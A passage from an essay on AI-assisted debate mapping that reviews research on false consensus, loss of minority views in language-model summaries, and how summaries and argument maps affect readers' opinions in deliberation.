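Better models will not reveal what contributors think about topics they never mention. Comment D doesn't mention trophy hunting, so only a vote could reveal its writer's opinion of it. Where contributors are still available, the two methods work well together, with software suggesting possible points of agreement from the texts and people voting on them. Otherwise, the map should label the agreement as inferred.

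The same warning applies to inferred camps. Plenz and colleagues had ChatGPT guess which groups, such as hunters or environmentalists, were likely to make each argument, and then compared the groups' views. An environmentalist who defended hunting could easily be counted as a hunter, which would make the two groups look further apart than they are. Human annotators found the guesses plausible, but they too were working from the text.

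### False common ground

Even when software identifies an agreement correctly, the agreement may be of little use. Across the hunting arguments, the concepts with the most agreement included poaching and stabbing animals to death, which everyone opposed. This doesn't help settle whether legal hunting should continue, and would matter only if the discussion turned to enforcement.

Agreement is also common in Polis. Gelauff found that about 82% of statements with at least ten votes drew more agreement than disagreement, so majority support for a statement is weak evidence of a breakthrough. A mapmaker can check whether anyone in the debate defends the opposite view. If nobody does, the statement probably doesn't belong at the top of the map.

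People can also agree on a statement because it is vague. In the Uber consultation, both groups wanted fair regulation but disagreed about whether Uber was already regulated enough. Both considered safety a top priority but disagreed about whose drivers were safer. Their agreement on liability insurance was more useful because officials could write it into a rule.

Language models can easily produce vague statements of this kind. *Computing consensus* (Connor, 2026) examines an experiment in which Polis's developers asked the model Claude to write statements likely to win consensus in Bowling Green, Kentucky. Claude wrote, for example, that infrastructure and public amenities "could use continued improvement and investment". Residents had written much sharper statements, and agreed by 509 votes to 23 that officials with connections to a project should not vote on it. Connor argues that Claude's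 statements smoothed over residents' conflicts with developers, internet companies and local officials, and warns of "illusions of consensus".

The comparison is somewhat unfair to Claude. Connor compared its six statements with the ten most popular of 896 comments, and residents never voted on Claude's versions. The experiment also dates from 2023, and Claude worked from a summary that had lost most of the detail. A newer model with better instructions could write something more specific. But asking a model for statements likely to win consensus encourages vagueness, because each detail gives somebody a reason to disagree. Asking it to specify who should do what, and at whose expense, would counter this.

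A list of popular statements can also be mistaken for a shared programme. Rogier de la Rive Box, who leads a civic association in the Netherlands, told Connor that his group stopped using Polis after one trial, partly because it reported consensus among statements with unrelated content. Polis groups people by their votes, without analysing what the statements mean. If ten statements each have 80% support and people's votes on them are independent, only about 11% of people would support all ten.

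People may also support the same conclusion for opposite reasons. Small and colleagues noticed from their map of the Uber debate that the people most strongly against regulation tended to be either firmly for Uber or firmly against it. Two such people might vote the same way on a statement about cutting regulation, one hoping to free Uber and the other hoping to free taxis. In the hunting example, C and F might both want to consult hunting communities, C hoping they will agree to protect rare species and F expecting them to defend their customs. C and F could stop agreeing once the communities answered.

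Some such agreements are still real. People who want drivers insured for different reasons can pass the same insurance rule, and it will work equally well for all of them. Agreement becomes a problem when the statement postpones the part that people disagree about. A follow-up vote can reveal the disagreement. For example, C and F would probably vote differently on "Consult hunting communities first, and respect their decision".

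People in the same camp can also hold their position for different reasons. Among opponents of a hunting ban, Plenz and colleagues found disagreement about "control" and "pleasure", which suggests that some defend hunting as a way to manage animal numbers and others as a pastime. A proposal to allow only culling might split these opponents, but a map that showed them as a single camp would not reveal that.

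### When to show agreement and when to show conflict

The case for showing agreement is strongest when people assume they disagree about everything. Small and colleagues built Polis on the hypothesis that showing people their common ground as it emerges would help break deadlocks. The Uber consultation is encouraging, but it was one case, and face-to-face discussion followed the voting. Agreement is also useful when deliberators draft recommendations, because they can quickly adopt the points they share, such as an insurance rule, and spend their time on harder questions.

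They need to see the conflicts earlier, when they are deciding which questions to discuss and which witnesses to hear. A map that shows only agreement could lead an assembly to spend a weekend refining what everyone already accepts. It can also favour whoever benefits from leaving things as they are. Connor mainly objects that Polis's developers treat political conflict as noise hiding an underlying consensus, when the conflict may be what people most need their representatives to deal with. Bowling Green's residents agreed about conflicts of interest, but in doing so they were complaining about people with power.

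Polis can show conflict as well as consensus. It finds the statements that set a group apart by dividing the group's probability of agreeing, P, by the P for everyone else. For "Culling deer protects woodland", this gives 0.75 / 0.25, so B, D and F are about three times as likely to agree as the others. The ratio does not show why they differ, and what deliberators can do about the difference depends on the reason. B and C, for example, disagree about the effects of hunting, so an ecologist could help them.

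A cares about the suffering of animals, while F cares about tradition and having a say. Singh calls this a value tension, a conflict between two legitimate values. Evidence about how animals die or how long a community has hunted may inform the choice, but participants still have to decide how much weight each value deserves. Singh cites an argument by Martín Carcasson and Leah Sprain that deliberation should bring out such tensions as well as agreement.

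Software cannot yet reliably identify value tensions. In Singh's final round of refining the instructions, the model's F1 was 0.17 for value tensions, compared with 0.35 for points of consensus and 0.46 for values. It often mistook one person weighing two options for a conflict between speakers. A person who has read the contributions should therefore write the tensions, preferably as questions that neither side would find insulting. For example, "Should tradition excuse cruelty?" favors one side because it assumes the practice is cruel. A more neutral question, which leaves the decision to the deliberators, is "When a community's customary hunting causes animals to suffer, how much should each count?"

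## Writing a summary without losing minority views

After finding the arguments, camps and tensions in a debate, a mapmaker still has to describe them in prose, and many readers will see nothing else. Suppose that a language model summarised the six hunting comments like this:

> Most people oppose a ban on hunting. They want to go on culling deer, feeding their families and supporting rural jobs. Others raised animal welfare considerations. Both sides care about nature. One suggestion was to ban only trophy hunting.

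The summary reads well, but it has six different faults:

| Fault | In the summary | In the comments |
|---|---|---|
| Omission | Nothing about custom or consultation | F's writer complains that nobody asked a community that has hunted for generations |
| Merging of distinct views | "Both sides care about nature" | B's writer thinks hunting helps nature, and C's writer thinks it is wiping out species |
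| Wrong proportions | "Most people oppose a ban" | Three of the six oppose it, one of them only probably |
| Invented claim | "Supporting rural jobs" | Nobody mentions jobs |
| Changed tone | "Animal welfare considerations" | A's writer calls shooting for fun cruel |
| Lost reason | "Culling deer" | B's writer wants culling because it protects young woodland |

Linking each sentence to its sources would help readers notice every fault except the omission of F. A summary can also mention F so vaguely that its content is lost. For example, "Some people raised cultural considerations" would merge the custom with the complaint about consultation and hide the fact that people were protesting.

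Language models probably harm minority views more by omitting them or merging them with others than by inventing claims, which is the models' best-known fault. *AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers That Reduce Political Bias* (Xia, Batorski and colleagues, 2026) examines 41,331 summaries of American news articles from AI features in three web browsers. On average, the article supported 82.8% of a summary's sentences and contradicted 2.5%. The other 14.7% contained something that the article neither confirmed nor ruled out. Most of the errors came from loose wording or added background, and fewer than 1% of all sentences made a claim with no basis in the article. However, each summary covered a single article, so the browsers did not have to fit hundreds of views into one summary.

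Common automatic scores for summaries can miss omissions. *Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries* (Cunningham, Cross and Greene, 2025) illustrates this with an invented debate among three people about office spending on doughnuts. On a widely used similarity measure, a summary that left out one of the speakers scored higher (0.71) than an accurate paraphrase of all three (0.62).

### One pass or several stages

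A language model writes a summary one word or part of a word at a time, based on its instructions, the contributions and what it has written so far. Nothing in this process ensures that the summary covers every contribution. A 400-word summary of 1,000 comments of 40 words each is only 1% as long as the comments. A point that hundreds of people repeat has many more chances to influence the summary than a point that one person makes.

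The mapmaker can instead have the model work in stages, for example summarising batches of comments and then summarising the summaries. Random batches make the views of small groups easy to lose. Suppose that 10 of the 1,000 commenters complain, like F's writer, that nobody asked them. In 20 random batches of 50, typically only one or two will contain more than one of these complaints. In the others, the complaint will be absent or look like an isolated remark. Because the model never receives all ten together, it may drop the complaint from every batch summary. Sorting the comments by theme first would avoid this.

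Cunningham and colleagues compared the two approaches on 1,242 speeches from 50 debates in the European Parliament, using five models. To score a summary, they had another model reconstruct each speaker's contribution from the summary alone, then compared the reconstruction with the original speech. This let them distinguish omission, where part of the speech is missing, from misattribution, where the summary credits speakers with things they did not say.

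When the models summarised a whole debate in one pass, most of them neglected speakers in the middle of the debate. Telling them to "give equal attention to all speakers" did not fix this, and it lowered GPT-5's scores throughout the debate. Summarising each speech separately before combining the results did not reliably help either. The most effective method added a step in which the model summarised all the issues, positions, arguments and proposals separately, then combined the four summaries.

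The published coefficients imply that, with Claude Sonnet 4, the improvement took the score for a speaker in the middle from about 0.17 to 0.26, but the score for the first speaker fell from 0.46 to 0.38. Speakers of less widely used languages still did worse, even when the models worked from official English translations. The Claude models also included more of what left-of-centre parties said, a bias that came mainly from leaving out more of the other parties' speeches.

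### When one side loses its reasons

Leaving arguments out of a summary can change which side seems to have the better case. *Evaluating LLM-Driven Summarisation of Parliamentary Debates with Computational Argumentation* (Cunningham, Cross and colleagues, 2026) represents a debate as a network of arguments that support or attack proposals. In its examples, each proposal starts with a score of 0.5 and each argument with a strength of 0.2. In the simplest case, n arguments on the same side have a combined strength of 1 − 0.8ⁿ, and the proposal's score changes by half the difference between the two sides' combined strengths.

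Leaving E aside, A and C support a hunting ban, while B, D and F attack it. The ban's score is therefore

0.5 + 0.5 × (0.36 − 0.488) ≈ 0.44

If a summary omits F and merges B into a general concern for nature, only D remains against the ban:

0.5 + 0.5 × (0.36 − 0.2) = 0.58

The ban now appears to have more support than opposition, although every sentence in the summary could be true.

The researchers scored summaries of two European Parliament debates. One proposal, to continue a programme for better regulation, scored 0.47 in the debate, 0.54 in a summary by Claude Sonnet and 0.89 in one by the smaller Claude Haiku. Haiku's summary kept three arguments for the proposal and only one against it.

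The method probably exaggerates the problem, because each additional argument counts for less than the one before. A debate with 20 arguments for a proposal and 10 against would score 0.55, but a proportional summary with four for and two against would score 0.62. A simpler measure, the average share of arguments that favoured a proposal, barely changed in Sonnet's summaries. It rose from 50% to 65% in one of Haiku's, so at least some of the distortion was real.

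### DeliberationBank

*Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) tests summaries of comments from the public. It introduces DeliberationBank, a collection of 3,000 written opinions on ten questions, from 300 Americans per question. Five questions offered two sides, such as whether the Trump administration's tariffs would have a positive or negative effect. The other five were open-ended, such as how AI had changed people's lives.

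Five models wrote 750 summaries from samples of these opinions, and six new participants judged each summary, for a total of 4,500 judgements. Participants first wrote their own opinion on the question, then rated how well the summary represented that opinion, how informative and neutral the summary was, and whether they would approve of policymakers using it. They also compared the summary with a second one.

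The researchers wanted to compare 18 models by scoring each summary against every opinion that went into it, which would have taken far too many human judgements. They tried general-purpose language models as judges, but the models' ratings never reached a correlation of 0.4 with people's, where 1 would be perfect agreement. So they trained a much smaller model on 3,600 of the human judgements. On the other 900, its ratings had an average correlation of about 0.48 with people's. On representativeness, the trained model reached 0.50, compared with 0.42 for GPT-5 after seeing five examples.

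The 18 models' average scores ranged from 0.55 to 0.62 on a scale from 0 to 1. Scores rose as the number of opinions in the input increased from 10 to about 100, then levelled off. That plateau is a poor reason to stop collecting comments at 100, because a view that 1% of people hold has a 37% chance of being absent from 100 comments but only a 5% chance of being absent from 300. Adding that view would barely change the average score, because the other 99% of opinions dominate it.

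The revised text reports that the order of the comments had no meaningful effect on the summaries. With 500 or 1,000 comments, the two models tested for this represented opinions from different parts of the list about equally well. The abstract of an early version reported that order did affect the summaries, and *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (2026) still repeats this finding. The revised list of contributions also still mentions order bias, apparently by mistake.

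This result may be compatible with the one from the European Parliament. Cunningham and colleagues gave speakers credit only for points that the summary attributed to them, while a comment in DeliberationBank could score well without anyone's name attached. They also found little order bias in GPT-5. A mapmaker using a different model can shuffle the comments, run the summary again and see what changes.

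### Two kinds of minority

The researchers collected another 1,000 opinions on each of the tariff and AI questions and identified minority views in two ways. First, they asked participants whether their opinion differed from that of most Americans, and counted those who said yes as a self-declared minority. Second, they used embeddings to find opinions with unusual content. On tariffs, they selected the 10% within each stance that stood out most from similar opinions, which gave 108 people.

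Both groups were less well represented than everyone else. The table shows how much lower their scores were:

| Question | Self-declared minority | Unusual opinions |
|---|---|---|
| Tariffs | Up to 0.08 | 0.03 |
| How AI has changed life | About 0.02 | 0.04 |

As a control, the researchers formed groups of randomly chosen opinions, the same size as the unusual groups. The difference was only 0.001 to 0.002, so group size does not explain the gaps. The researchers had rescaled the ratings, so a gap of 0.08 corresponds to about two-thirds of a point on the original five-point scale, and 0.03 to about a quarter of a point. These differences are modest on average, but a few opinions could still have been left out entirely.

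Across all ten questions, the 18 models' gaps for unusual opinions ranged only from 0.031 to 0.040. The models date from 2025, and newer ones probably write better summaries overall. But the strongest and weakest models had such similar gaps that a better model alone seems unlikely to solve the problem.

Fewer than 10% of the people in either minority group belonged to both. On tariffs, based on the published figures, about 18 people appear to have belonged to both, compared with about 12 expected by chance. One participant felt in the minority for being unsure about tariffs and wanting more data, though many others had written much the same. Another made the very unusual argument that tariffs would restart conversations about race, but did not feel in the minority.

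A mapmaker therefore has to look for both kinds. A question on the consultation form can identify people who feel outnumbered, and software can find unusual texts. The software compared each opinion with its 20 nearest neighbours, so it could easily miss a group of 30 people who all made F's complaint in similar words. Neither method identifies members of a minority community, whose opinions about hunting may be quite ordinary.

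The trained judge is the main weakness in this evidence. When the researchers tested it on two new questions, about phones in schools and flexible work, its correlation with human judgments fell to between 0.05 and 0.23, depending on the measure. It might also be less reliable on unfamiliar opinions, and could give them low scores even when the summary covered them. The random control would not reveal this error. Ratings from the minority contributors themselves would be better evidence.

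### What survives retelling

When a model summarises in stages, it often retells text that a model has already retold. Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026) tested an extreme case in *Lost Before Translation* by passing texts through 100 retellings. At each step, Google's Gemini 3.0 Flash received only the previous version and an instruction to pass on the important parts. The researchers repeated each chain 100 times.

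One text contained four frames about a proposal to allow apartment buildings in neighbourhoods of single-family houses, and another contained four about whether a university should host a controversial speaker. Each text had two frames in favour and two against. On each side, one frame was strong, meaning that people readily think of it and find it persuasive, and the other was weak. After 100 retellings, an average of 25% of the strong frames' key ideas survived, compared with 14% of the weak frames'. The survival rate was almost the same for frames in favour (19%) and against (20%).

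Weak frames fared badly mainly when they shared a text with other frames. The environmental case for apartments kept 34% of its key ideas when it was the only frame in the text, but 14% when the other three were included. On average, competition reduced the proportion of key ideas kept by 15 percentage points for weak frames and three for strong ones, but with only eight frames, this difference could be due to chance. The other weak frame in the housing debate was residents' right to a say in zoning decisions, which is close to F's complaint that nobody asked.

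Qualifications and tone changed too. In a news story, hedges such as "likely to increase" typically disappeared after a single retelling. A text about data privacy began with three perspectives, but on average fewer than one was still recognisable at the end. The model often replaced phrases such as "one perspective emphasises" with impersonal factors or pillars, so readers could no longer tell that people disagreed. Angry posts mostly stayed angry through the chain, but when the model then rewrote them for a human reader, the share that were mainly angry fell from 94% to 59%.

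The researchers tested one model on texts written for the experiment, and a real consultation summary wouldn't go through 100 retellings. But most of the loss of facts happened within the first 20 retellings, and most of the loss of hedges within the first few. An instruction to pass on "the important parts" also encourages a model to drop the rest, as do many ordinary requests for a summary.

The news summaries look more reassuring. Xia and colleagues found that 28% of left-leaning articles and 33% of right-leaning ones received less slanted summaries, while about 95% of neutral articles received neutral summaries. They also found that 56% of angry articles received calmer summaries. However, the browsers toned down 41% of articles that favoured Republicans but only 23% of those that opposed them, which may reflect differences in how the articles were written.

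The two studies are compatible because political slant differs from coverage. A summary can treat two sides equally by keeping the strongest argument from each and dropping the others, which is roughly what happened in the retelling experiment. "Supporters of a ban object to cruelty, while opponents hunt for food" has no anger and no obvious slant, so a mapmaker who checked only for neutrality would approve it, even though it omits F entirely.

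### Should a summary mirror numbers or cover reasons?

A summary can give each view space in proportion to the number of people who hold it, or it can cover every distinct reason, however few people gave it. In a proportional summary of 400 words, a view held by 1% of contributors gets four words. That is enough to say "Nobody consulted hunting communities" but not to explain why consultation matters.

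*Generative Social Choice* (2023) develops a formal version of the proportional approach, using a language model and a voting rule to condense 100 people's opinions into five statements. It builds on a principle called justified representation. If k statements are chosen to represent n people, and at least n/k of those people agree with the same possible statement, then at least one person in that group must agree with a statement on the final list.

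The principle guarantees nothing to groups smaller than n/k. In a consultation with 13,500 submissions, such as Ireland's on abortion, a list would need more than 1,000 statements for the principle to cover 13 people who made the same point.

The principle can also be too easy to satisfy. *Algorithmic Approaches to Opinion Selection for Online Deliberation* (2026) points out that two very popular statements might satisfy it in a list of seven, leaving the other five places open to any statement. To avoid this problem, the 2023 paper proposes a stricter version in which each statement represents about the same number of people.

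Covering every view can also mislead, by overstating minority views. A follow-up, *Generative Social Choice* (2025), considers a list that gives equal space to a statement and its opposite, although many more people agree with one than the other. Readers could easily think that opinion was evenly divided. The paper proposes giving each view space in proportion to the number of people who hold it.

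Giving each view space in proportion to its support makes most sense when the contributors are a random sample of the public. In an open consultation, the proportions mostly reflect who wrote in. People who are deliberating also need reasons more than totals, because an argument isn't weaker when only one person makes it. For them, a summary should cover each distinct reason at least once and report the numbers separately.

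This approach requires someone to decide whether "hunting feeds my family" and "hunting feeds my village" are one reason or two. A lobby group could also gain space by sending in 50 different arguments instead of 50 copies of one. A mapmaker can limit this by grouping closely related reasons, but every grouping risks merging views that their holders consider different.

### Remedies and their costs

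The simplest remedy is a quota, where the mapmaker lists the views before the model starts writing and requires at least one sentence on each. This makes omissions easy to spot, but only for views on the list, so an early mistake in choosing the themes would still remove F. Quotas also make summaries longer. At 20 words each, 200 distinct reasons would take 4,000 words, and a busy official might read only the first page.

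A quota can make every view look equally common unless the summary also states counts. Ordinary software should calculate these from the labels, so that the word "most" doesn't depend on a language model's estimate. Percentages need a total beside them. DeliberationBank instructed models to leave out the number of participants and give any statistics as percentages. Under those instructions, someone reading "17% mentioned local custom" couldn't tell that this was one person out of six.

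Counts don't guarantee a balanced text. *Explanation Systems for Approval-Based Multiwinner Voting* (2026) describes a summary of 75 comments from Bowling Green that seemed to cover some topics much more fully than others, judging by labels the researchers assigned by hand. Labelling errors also make the counts less accurate, and readers may mistake the counts for a poll or dismiss a point because only one person made it.

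A separate minority report would give unusual and self-declared minority views a page of their own, preferably in the contributors' words. It would keep the tone and reasons that a summary tends to lose. But it would set these views apart as marginal, and officials might never read it. Quoting someone from a small community could reveal who they are, so the mapmaker should ask their permission first.

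Contributors can also correct the summary themselves. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) proposes linking each clause to the contributions behind it and letting participants challenge how the system represents them or ask for a different framing. The person who wrote F would notice at once that it was missing, whereas an official checking the finished summary might not. This requires another round of participation, and people who already feel ignored may be the least likely to return.

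A summary of the six comments that used quotas and counts might read:

> Six people commented. Two favour at least a partial ban. One calls shooting animals for fun cruel, and the other says hunting is wiping out rare species. Three oppose a ban or seem to. One says culling deer protects young woodland, another says their family eats what it shoots, and the third says their people have hunted here for generations and nobody asked them. The sixth would ban trophy hunting but allow hunting for food.

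This is nearly twice as long as the comments. A summary that covers every point saves readers time only when many people make the same points, so almost all the savings come from the majority's comments. Rare views need about as much space in a good summary as in the original comments.

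## How maps and summaries affect people who read them

Even an accurate map can do harm if it discourages people from talking. Errors in a map may do little harm if people mostly ignore it. Few researchers have tested how people respond to a map of a whole debate. Most studies have tested something simpler, such as a diagram of one argument, a chatbot that joins a discussion or a summary at the top of a web page. The participants were usually volunteers who had no decision to make.

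Several of the experiments report a result as Cohen's d, which is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation (a measure of how much individuals vary). If d is 0.25, the average member of the higher-scoring group scores above about 60% of the other group.

### Making arguments easier to follow

In *Short Report on Initial Polarization/Argument Visualization Study*, Cullen and Sharma tested whether a diagram helps people judge an argument fairly when they dislike its conclusion. They adapted a magazine essay into a case for a wall on the US border with Mexico. Some participants read it as prose, while others saw the same claims in an argument map that used colours, lines and shapes to show which claims supported which. All participants knew that a comprehension quiz would affect their pay.

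Among prose readers, opponents of the wall rated the argument as less intelligent than supporters did, but among map readers, attitudes to the wall did not predict the ratings. Opponents who saw the map rated the argument higher than opponents who read the prose (d = 0.63, plausible range 0.20 to 1.1).

Cullen and Sharma then rearranged the claims in the diagram so that it looked much the same but no longer contained an argument. The partisan gap returned, with average ratings of 3.6 from opponents and 4.8 from supporters, so the original map's effect did not come from its appearance alone. Readers of the jumbled map did not differ significantly from readers of the prose on any measure. They apparently did not rate the diagram much lower for making no sense, so readers of a debate map might also overlook wrong links between claims, especially if they like the conclusion.

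Cullen and Sharma suggest that maps have an advantage over prose because they take less effort to read. In their account, people who read an argument in prose have to hold its parts in their heads, so they tend to judge their own simplified version, and their existing views affect how they simplify it. Cullen and Sharma planned to test this by giving readers a second mental task, which should shrink the map's advantage if the explanation is right. Their pilot had only about 190 people in its two main conditions and examined several outcomes and subgroups, so some of its findings may be due to chance.

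The map also made opponents more supportive of the wall, by 0.28 points on a seven-point scale, compared with 0.06 for opponents who read the prose. When a map shows only one side, it is hard to tell whether readers have become fairer or have just been persuaded by its arguments.

Summaries of two-sided debates had no clear benefit in *Towards Healthy Engagement with Online Debates* (Rieger, Shaheen and colleagues, 2022). Its 212 participants each saw a page of 18 short comments on a topic they felt strongly about, such as capital punishment. The comments made six arguments, three on each side. About three-quarters of participants also saw a summary listing four of the arguments, with the other two behind a button. Participants then had to say which of ten arguments had appeared in the comments. The summaries did not significantly improve their answers about arguments against their own view.

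This test could easily have missed a benefit. Three of its five opposing arguments had appeared and two had not, so answering yes every time would have scored 60%, close to the average of 64%. The comments were also short and tidy, and participants spent only about three and a half minutes on the page, so they may not have needed a summary. Those who saw a summary did soften their attitudes more, by 0.9 to 1.1 points on a seven-point scale, compared with 0.6 for the others. Rieger and colleagues had not planned that comparison and present it as an idea for a later study.

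When judging whether an argument had appeared, participants were right about 82.5% of those that had but only 42.6% of those that had not. People deliberating with an incomplete map may therefore believe it covered arguments it left out.

### Adding the arguments a group has missed

A debate map can also work in the background, supplying arguments that a discussion lacks. In *LLM-Based Bot Broadens the Range of Arguments in Online Discussions*, Vuk, Sarasua and Gilardi (2025) had groups of four or five people discuss by text for ten minutes whether AI should be used in healthcare. The researchers had compiled a list of arguments from a survey of 66 experts. After two, five and eight minutes, a language model compared the conversation with the list, and a program called ArgumentBot raised a randomly chosen missing argument. It introduced each one with "Have you considered" and a short explanation.

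The researchers varied how the bot appeared to participants and counted the distinct arguments that each group made:

| | No bot | Bot as participant | Bot as moderator | Bot as AI participant | Bot as AI moderator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment (1,786 people) | 14.7 | 16.2 | 16.2 | Not tested | Not tested |
| Second experiment (2,611 people) | 15.4 | 16.2 | 17.4 | 16.4 | 16.6 |

Groups with a bot made one or two more arguments on average. The counts for individuals also rose significantly, except in the second experiment when the bot appeared as a participant. But the bot suggested up to three arguments per discussion, and the counts included any that participants took up. So groups may have picked up one or two of its suggestions without thinking of any new arguments themselves. That is still useful if the aim is to make sure a group considers a point such as F's complaint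 about consultation.

Participants did not share the conversation more equally when the bot was there. In the second experiment, they felt they had less opportunity to contribute, and in most conditions they rated the discussion as less representative, by 0.15 to 0.19 standard deviations. The bot may have taken up too much of the ten-minute chat, or its suggestions may have made people notice how much their group had missed, in which case the lower ratings would reflect better judgement.

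Missing arguments may matter most in groups that mostly agree. Suppose four hunters each know two arguments against a hunting ban that the others don't, and all know the same single argument for it. After a full discussion, each will know eight arguments against and one for. All four could become more opposed to a ban without anyone lying or pressuring the others. Psychologists call this explanation persuasive arguments theory. If a map supplied four more arguments for a ban, each hunter would know eight against and five for.

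In *Consensus or Diversity?* (2026), Xia, Wang and colleagues tested two AI assistants for group discussions. The first used a survey of more than 12,000 Dutch people to find a kind of person whose views the group had not raised, then argued from that point of view. The second summarised the discussion, pointed out common ground and suggested compromises. Sixteen master's students in four groups tried both assistants while discussing offshore wind power and compulsory home energy improvements.

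Most groups' average position became more moderate with the assistant that added missing views. Two of the four groups moved further in the direction they already leaned with the assistant that summarised, and the largest shift was in a group where three of the four members had opposed the policy. Students rated the assistant that added views higher for balancing the arguments (5.17 compared with 3.98) and the one that summarised higher for finding common ground.

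Four groups are too few for firm conclusions, and *Consensus or Diversity?* presents its results as descriptive. No group held a discussion without AI, so the summaries may have pushed two groups towards an extreme, or may only have failed to stop a drift that was already happening. Either problem is less likely in a citizens' assembly, because random selection usually brings in people from several sides.

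### Summaries of a group's own views

The Habermas Machine, a system from Google DeepMind, writes a statement of a group's common ground. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, tested it with 5,734 people in Britain, mostly in groups of about five:

1. Each person privately writes a short opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.
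2. A language model drafts many possible group statements, and a second model predicts how each person would rank them.
3. The system combines the predicted rankings, as in an election with ranked votes, to decide which statements to show.
4. Participants rank those statements and write criticisms of the winner.
5. The system uses the criticisms to write new statements, and participants rank them again.

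In one experiment, participants in each of 75 groups compared the machine's statement with a human mediator's and preferred the machine's 56% of the time. This is a modest lead over amateurs who had some training and were promised a bonus for each win. The machine's statements were also longer, averaging 126 words compared with 105, but when the researchers controlled for length, they still found that participants endorsed the machine's statements more strongly.

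A preference for a statement doesn't show that it is more accurate. Outside raters found the machine's statements clearer and more informative, but didn't rate them significantly higher or lower for summarising the opinions fairly or including the minority view.

Participants' opinions also moved closer together. Tessler and colleagues measured agreement as the gap between the percentages of a group on each side of an issue, so a group split four to one scores 60 and a group split three to two scores 20. The average score rose by about eight points. One person changing sides in a group of five can raise the score by 40, so the average rise equals about one such change in every five discussions.

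In a comparison experiment, people read and rated one another's opinions without seeing a group statement, and their positions did not converge. This is some of the best evidence that a summary can affect people in a way that the original contributions do not. The AI may not be the cause, though, because positions converged similarly in the rounds where the human mediator's statement won.

Convergence is only welcome if the summary represents the minority fairly. On a scale from one stance to the other, the first statements gave minority opinions a weight of 0.29, matching the average size of the minority. After the criticisms, the weight rose to 0.36. People still moved towards the majority more often than towards the minority, but those who saw more majority-leaning statements did not move further than others. These checks measure only stance, so a statement could pass them and still leave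 out a minority's reasons.

The researchers also ran a virtual assembly with 200 people representative of the British population. Over three one-hour sessions, support for trying to reduce the number of people in prison rose from 60% to 75%, while views on Brexit did not change. The sessions had no expert witnesses or fact-finding, and the system does not check facts, so a group could agree on a mistaken view.

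These participants could also ask for changes to a statement that misrepresented them, whereas deliberators usually read a map of other people's comments.

### Slanted summaries and anchoring

A one-sided summary can move readers' opinions even without discussion. Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025), in *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*, showed 2,004 people imitation search pages about debated health issues. Each page had an AI summary emphasising benefits, one emphasising harms, or no summary. Compared with people shown no summary, readers of the benefit summaries became more favourable by 0.25 standard deviations and readers of the harm summaries less favourable by 0.27. Two assemblies given opposite summaries might therefore start with average attitudes about half a standard deviation apart. The harm summaries also reduced support for related policies by 0.23 standard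 deviations, but the benefit summaries did not significantly increase it.

Xu and colleagues considered two explanations. People with limited attention may use a summary as a shortcut to a conclusion instead of comparing sources. They may also be subject to anchoring, the tendency to rely too much on the first information they receive. If anchoring matters, a summary should have less effect in the middle of a page than at the top.

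The summary's position affected attitudes overall, but the difference was clear only for the harm summaries (d = 0.17). Position had no significant effect on policy support or on what people intended to do. Anchoring is therefore probably only part of the explanation, and moving a slanted summary further down the page will not make it safe. The control group saw no summary, so a one-sided paragraph written by a person might have had as much effect.

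The benefit summaries had more influence on people who knew little about the issue and on people who trusted AI. The first result should concern assembly organisers, because many members will know little about the topic when they receive the briefing.

Organisers are unlikely to ask for a slanted map, but a model can add slant without being asked. According to UC San Diego's *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?*, people were 32% more likely to buy a product after reading a chatbot's summary of a review than after reading the original. Live Science's *Reading AI summaries makes people more likely to buy something* adds that the experiment had 70 participants and that the chatbots changed the sentiment of 26.5% of reviews. Yale University's *AI’s hidden bias* (2026) reports that chatbots' summaries of historical events can shift political opinions even when nobody has asked the chatbots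 to persuade.

Readers may not realise how much summaries influence them. In *First Impressions*, Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) had 278 people read Amazon's AI summaries and customers' own reviews. Participants said they preferred the reviews, but they often underestimated the summaries' effect on them.

It is unclear how far results about shopping and searching apply to an assembly, where other people can object. Members who know better could correct a slanted summary during discussion. But if everyone at a table has read the same summary, they may all share the same mistake, and hearing it from one another could make them more confident in it.

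Two social media experiments come closer to testing discussion. In *AI summaries in social media improve dialogue but reduce engagement*, Heseltine, Bail and colleagues (2026) added AI summaries to simulated conversation threads. The summaries improved the quality of people's comments without systematically making them more toxic or negative. But people engaged less with the threads, and their comments became more similar in meaning to the summaries. The researchers conclude that the summaries acted as anchors for the discussion.

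If a map influences what its readers discuss, their discussion could make a poor map look accurate. Suppose an assembly reads a map that presents hunting as a choice between cruelty and food, then spends a day talking about cruelty and food. An organiser who compared the map with the transcript would find a close match, but members might have focused on those topics because they had read the map.

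The form of a summary also affects readers. In *Narratives and Perspectives*, Govers, Sew and colleagues (2026) compared two types of AI summary of online discussions in an experiment with 144 people. Showing the percentages of commenters who agreed and disagreed made people conform to the majority more than reading the comments alone did. Summaries in words made polarised discussions seem more balanced than they were, and readers changed their opinions less.

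These results complicate the advice to cover every distinct reason and report the numbers separately. The reasons alone could make a lopsided debate look even, while the numbers could encourage people to follow the majority. A sensible compromise might be to show deliberators the reasons first and the numbers only after discussion, but nobody seems to have tested this order.

### When the map is hard work

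People who build a map themselves have to think about how each point fits with the others, and they have to learn the software. For discussing online news, the Scholio project tested the voting platform Polis and Deliberatorium, where participants build a structured argument map together. More than 1,500 people from around the world took part. Some groups also received an exercise in taking other people's perspectives, meant to encourage empathy.

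Morrell, Spada and Smith (2022) report in *The Effects of Argument Visualization Platforms and Empathy Induction on Emotions* that neither the argument visualization platforms nor the empathy exercise significantly reduced negative feelings. They think this was probably because the platforms were unfamiliar and frustrating. These problems were not limited to the demanding platform. In *The Potential of Argument Visualisation Platforms to Promote Humility in Public Discourse*, which describes the project, Morrell, Smith and Spada say that Polis simplifies participation to include more people.

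The measure covered any negative feelings during the experiment, so it may have combined anger at other people with annoyance at the software. A map might have reduced the anger while causing the annoyance. BCause's structured discussions had better results, which is another reason not to give up on building maps. But an assembly that wants members to build one should set aside time for practice, or have a facilitator operate the software while members decide where each point belongs.

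### Trust in AI facilitation

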